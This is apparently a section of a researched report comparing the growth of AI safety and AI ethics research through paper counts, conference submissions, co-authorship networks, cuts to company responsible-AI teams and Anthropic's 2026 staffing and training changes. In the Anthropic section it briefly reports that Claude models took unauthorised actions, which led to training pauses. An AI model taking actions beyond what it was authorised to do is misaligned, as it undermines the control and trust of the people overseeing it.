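Silva provides the most detailed yearly counts, based on the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers. In these counts, safety means research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, including research on misuse and loss of control. Ethics means research on harm to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that no one is accountable for.

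On these definitions, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and the number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213. The share of ethics papers rose over that period, since about 920 in 2025 would have been enough to keep it at its 2020 level. But at the seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, when there were 836 ethics papers and 1,255 safety papers.

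The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found a much more even pattern. It used keywords to find papers at six conferences. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of papers on security and safety rose by 132%, and the number on fairness and bias rose by 118%. Both numbers nearly doubled in 2024 alone.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, covers research well beyond conference papers. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety were released between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period, with an especially big jump in 2023, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research. ETO's earlier *The state of global AI safety research* gave the same share for 2017 to 2022.

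| Source | Safety papers | Ethics or fairness papers | Share of all AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, ten conferences | 34 (2020), 1,282 (2025) | 318 (2020), 1,213 (2025) | Safety 0.5% to 6.4%; ethics 4.6% to 6.0% |
| Stanford HAI, six conferences | 276 (2023), 641 (2025) | 212 (2023), 462 (2025) | All responsible AI: about 8% at general conferences, flat since 2019 |
| ETO, articles worldwide | Up 312% from 2018 to 2023 | Partly counted as safety | Safety about 2% |

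The counts differ mainly because the sources define safety research differently. ETO includes work on bias in AI systems and on explaining their decisions, so its total combines much of both camps' research. Stanford HAI's category includes ordinary computer security. Silva's definition is the narrowest and the closest to catastrophic risk work, and the count based on it shows the steepest growth.

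Silva checked how much the definition matters by comparing results with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified many of the same papers. Silva's model put 81% of the papers they called ethics in the same class, but only 27% of the papers they called safety. It classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. The ethics totals are therefore more dependable than the safety totals. Still, the rate of classification errors would have to change enormously from year to year to produce a 38-fold increase.

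### What the new safety papers were about

In Silva's data, safety's share of papers rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. The warnings of spring 2023 could not have had much effect before about then, because NeurIPS, the largest of the ten conferences, stopped accepting submissions for 2023 on 17 May, 13 days before the extinction statement.

However, the release of ChatGPT could explain the timing just as well. The chatbot gave researchers a new and very popular system to study, and in July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a capable language model that academics could download and examine internally. New grants and jobs in AI safety also became available over the same period.

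The subjects of the papers help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. In 2020, about six safety papers in Silva's collection dealt with attacking, defending, testing or restraining models. By 2025 there were about 770, an increase that accounts for roughly three fifths of the growth in safety research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also grew a great deal. But agent foundations, the theoretical work closest to Eliezer Yudkowsky's, grew only from about six papers to about eight.

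Over the six years, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers mainly concerned biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI, or ways to control a model that might be working against its users. There would probably be more of them if fear of extinction had been the main reason researchers took up safety work. Catastrophic risk researchers could fairly reply that interpretability is meant to help with these dangers, and that much of their work appears in preprints and blog posts. Still, the conference record looks more like a response to chatbots than to warnings about extinction.

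Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reached a compatible conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research. They found that much safety work addresses practical problems with current systems, such as inputs designed to fool a model. They argued that equating safety with preventing extinction could put off researchers who work on those problems. A rise in safety papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean a rise in catastrophic risk work, and some of those papers may help work on near-term harms.

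ETO's figures by country also suggest that the warnings were not the main cause. In the United States and Britain, where the warnings received heavy coverage, yearly safety articles increased by 66% and 119% between 2019 and 2024. They increased by 365% in China and 1,481% in India. India started from a low base and other AI research was growing too, so this is only weak evidence. American researchers still wrote the most safety articles.

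### Submissions to FAccT

Submissions show researchers' choices better than published papers do, because reviewers have not yet filtered them. FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, is one of the main conferences for work on near-term harms. It received 725 submissions in 2024 and 812 in 2025, according to FAccT (2025). FAccT (2026) reported another record, 985 submissions.

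That is an increase of 36% in two years, which makes an exodus from the field unlikely. But submissions to CHI, the leading conference on how people interact with computers, grew faster, rising by 66% over the same two years, from 4,046 to 6,730, according to CHI (2025). FAccT may have missed some researchers who would otherwise have joined it, though CHI covers a much wider range of subjects and probably benefited more from interest in chatbots.

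The number of papers FAccT accepted rose faster than submissions, from 218 to 325, partly because of a new rule. In 2026, reviewers could for the first time ask authors to revise and resubmit a paper, and 216 papers got in that way. Some of the 36% growth in submissions may also come from faster writing rather than more researchers. FAccT's organisers reported that reviewers suspected that some authors had used language models without disclosing it.

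### How often the two fields write together

Roytburg and Miller based their finding that most collaborations stay within one field on a network that links any two people who have written a paper together. In this network, safety and ethics authors were moderately farther apart than chance would predict. Chains of five links or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random.

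They also argued that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But the figure was still 53% after they shuffled the field labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whichever field they belong to.

None of this shows whether the extinction warnings drove the fields apart, because the network combines papers from 2020 to 2025. It also leaves out the 78% of authors who had only one paper in the collection. That group includes many newcomers, who are the most likely to have chosen their subject during a surge.

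Citations might show influence between people who never work together, but Roytburg and Miller left them out because they considered citations a noisy sign of how researchers received a work. For example, a safety author may cite a paper on bias only to say that it concerns a different problem.

### Cuts to responsible-AI teams

Large technology companies cut several teams that worked on near-term harms, but the best-known cuts began before the warnings of 2023.

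| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta | Disbanded its Responsible Innovation team |
| November 2022 | Twitter | Dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Microsoft | Reduced its ethics and society team to about seven people, then eliminated it |
| November 2023 | Meta | Split up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to generative AI |
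| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI |

The first three rows all came before the pause letter, so neither it nor the extinction statement can explain them. Twitter had just changed owners, and the whole industry was laying off staff. The newsletter Platformer reported that a Microsoft executive told the team that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. The team's work was competing with pressure to release products, not with concern about extinction. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its rules on responsible AI.

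Meta made its second cut after the warnings, but it moved people to product development rather than catastrophic risk work. Meta's leaders were also among those who played down the risk of extinction.

OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted less than a year despite the publicity about catastrophe. Microsoft's team had also been cut despite concern about bias.

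The companies that kept publishing paid less attention to bias in their research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. They found that the companies focused increasingly on aligning and testing models before release and less on problems after release, including bias. This is some of the better evidence for displacement, but the same shift could occur if companies simply preferred to study their models in the laboratory and leave the effects on customers to others.

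Company safety policies have a similar emphasis. Silva notes that in most of these frameworks, developers promise safeguards when risks from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control reach certain levels, but set no such threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. These frameworks affect research by influencing which tests companies pay people to build.

### Why people changed subject

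Researchers had become more supportive of safety work well before the warnings. A survey of machine learning researchers in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% wanted the field to give safety higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The two surveys defined safety differently, which may explain some of the increase.

Later surveys by the research group AI Impacts put the figure at 69% in 2022 and 70% in autumn 2023. The pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came between these two surveys, and seem to have made almost no difference to this opinion. They could still have changed what people did about it. For example, a student who already thought safety deserved more work might have entered the field only after seeing that it offered a career.

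Yoshua Bengio is the most famous researcher who changed subject. He has said that ChatGPT made him rethink how soon AI might match people, and that his public warnings followed. He turned his research towards preventing catastrophe in 2023, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to design safer kinds of AI. His warnings may have influenced younger researchers, but his case is little evidence of how often that happened.

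Concern about safety can also lead people to join the companies building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people and that many came because of some responsible practice it was known for. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Some of those recruits go on to make models more capable, as Jacob Coxon did.

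Applications to safety training programmes would respond to a surge in media attention sooner than papers do, but apparently no programme has published weekly application figures from around the time of a major warning. Apparently nobody has asked a large sample of researchers why they took up or dropped a subject either. Without such evidence, publication counts can show that a field grew, but not whether its new members would otherwise have studied bias, computer vision or something outside AI.

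### Anthropic's changes in 2026

The clearest cases of people changing what they work on come from inside Anthropic, where managers can reassign staff in a day. In late summer 2026, after its Claude models had taken unauthorised actions, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The reassigned teams had to meet security conditions before they could go back.

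Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI as a direct result of the open letter from AI company employees on pacing development. Its example was a pseudonymous commentator who asked on X whether the pauses were a "success story" for the letter. This is weak evidence that the letter caused the pauses, because the same incidents had prompted both the letter and Anthropic's security review. All of this happened before Coxon resigned.

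Anthropic made two further changes that autumn, which Amodei announced on 30 November. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei saw the 14-day wait as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

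Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. That rules out a new incident as the cause, but not public attention. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, days after Coxon's posts, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the November announcement. He did not attribute the decision to either.

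A reader of the essay commented on StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic was taking other costly steps besides the delay, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, catastrophic risk work gained people who had been making AI more powerful, while work on near-term harms would have lost no one and gained little.

The delay may be too short to matter much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

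### The delay between choosing a subject and publishing

A change of subject takes much longer to become visible among researchers outside companies. They have to learn the new field, do the work, write it up and wait for reviewers. For FAccT's June 2026 conference, authors submitted papers by 13 January and received final decisions on 15 April, so even a finished paper took about five months to reach an audience. A doctoral student who picks a new topic may need a year or more to produce something to submit.

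Silva left 2026 out of the count because several conferences had not yet published their papers. Even a complete count for that year would be almost no use for measuring the effect of the September surge. Someone who switched to catastrophic risk work on the day Coxon resigned, or who stopped studying bias that week, would have had about four months to meet a January deadline for a conference in summer 2027. Most would need longer, so any large effect on publications is more likely to appear in 2028.
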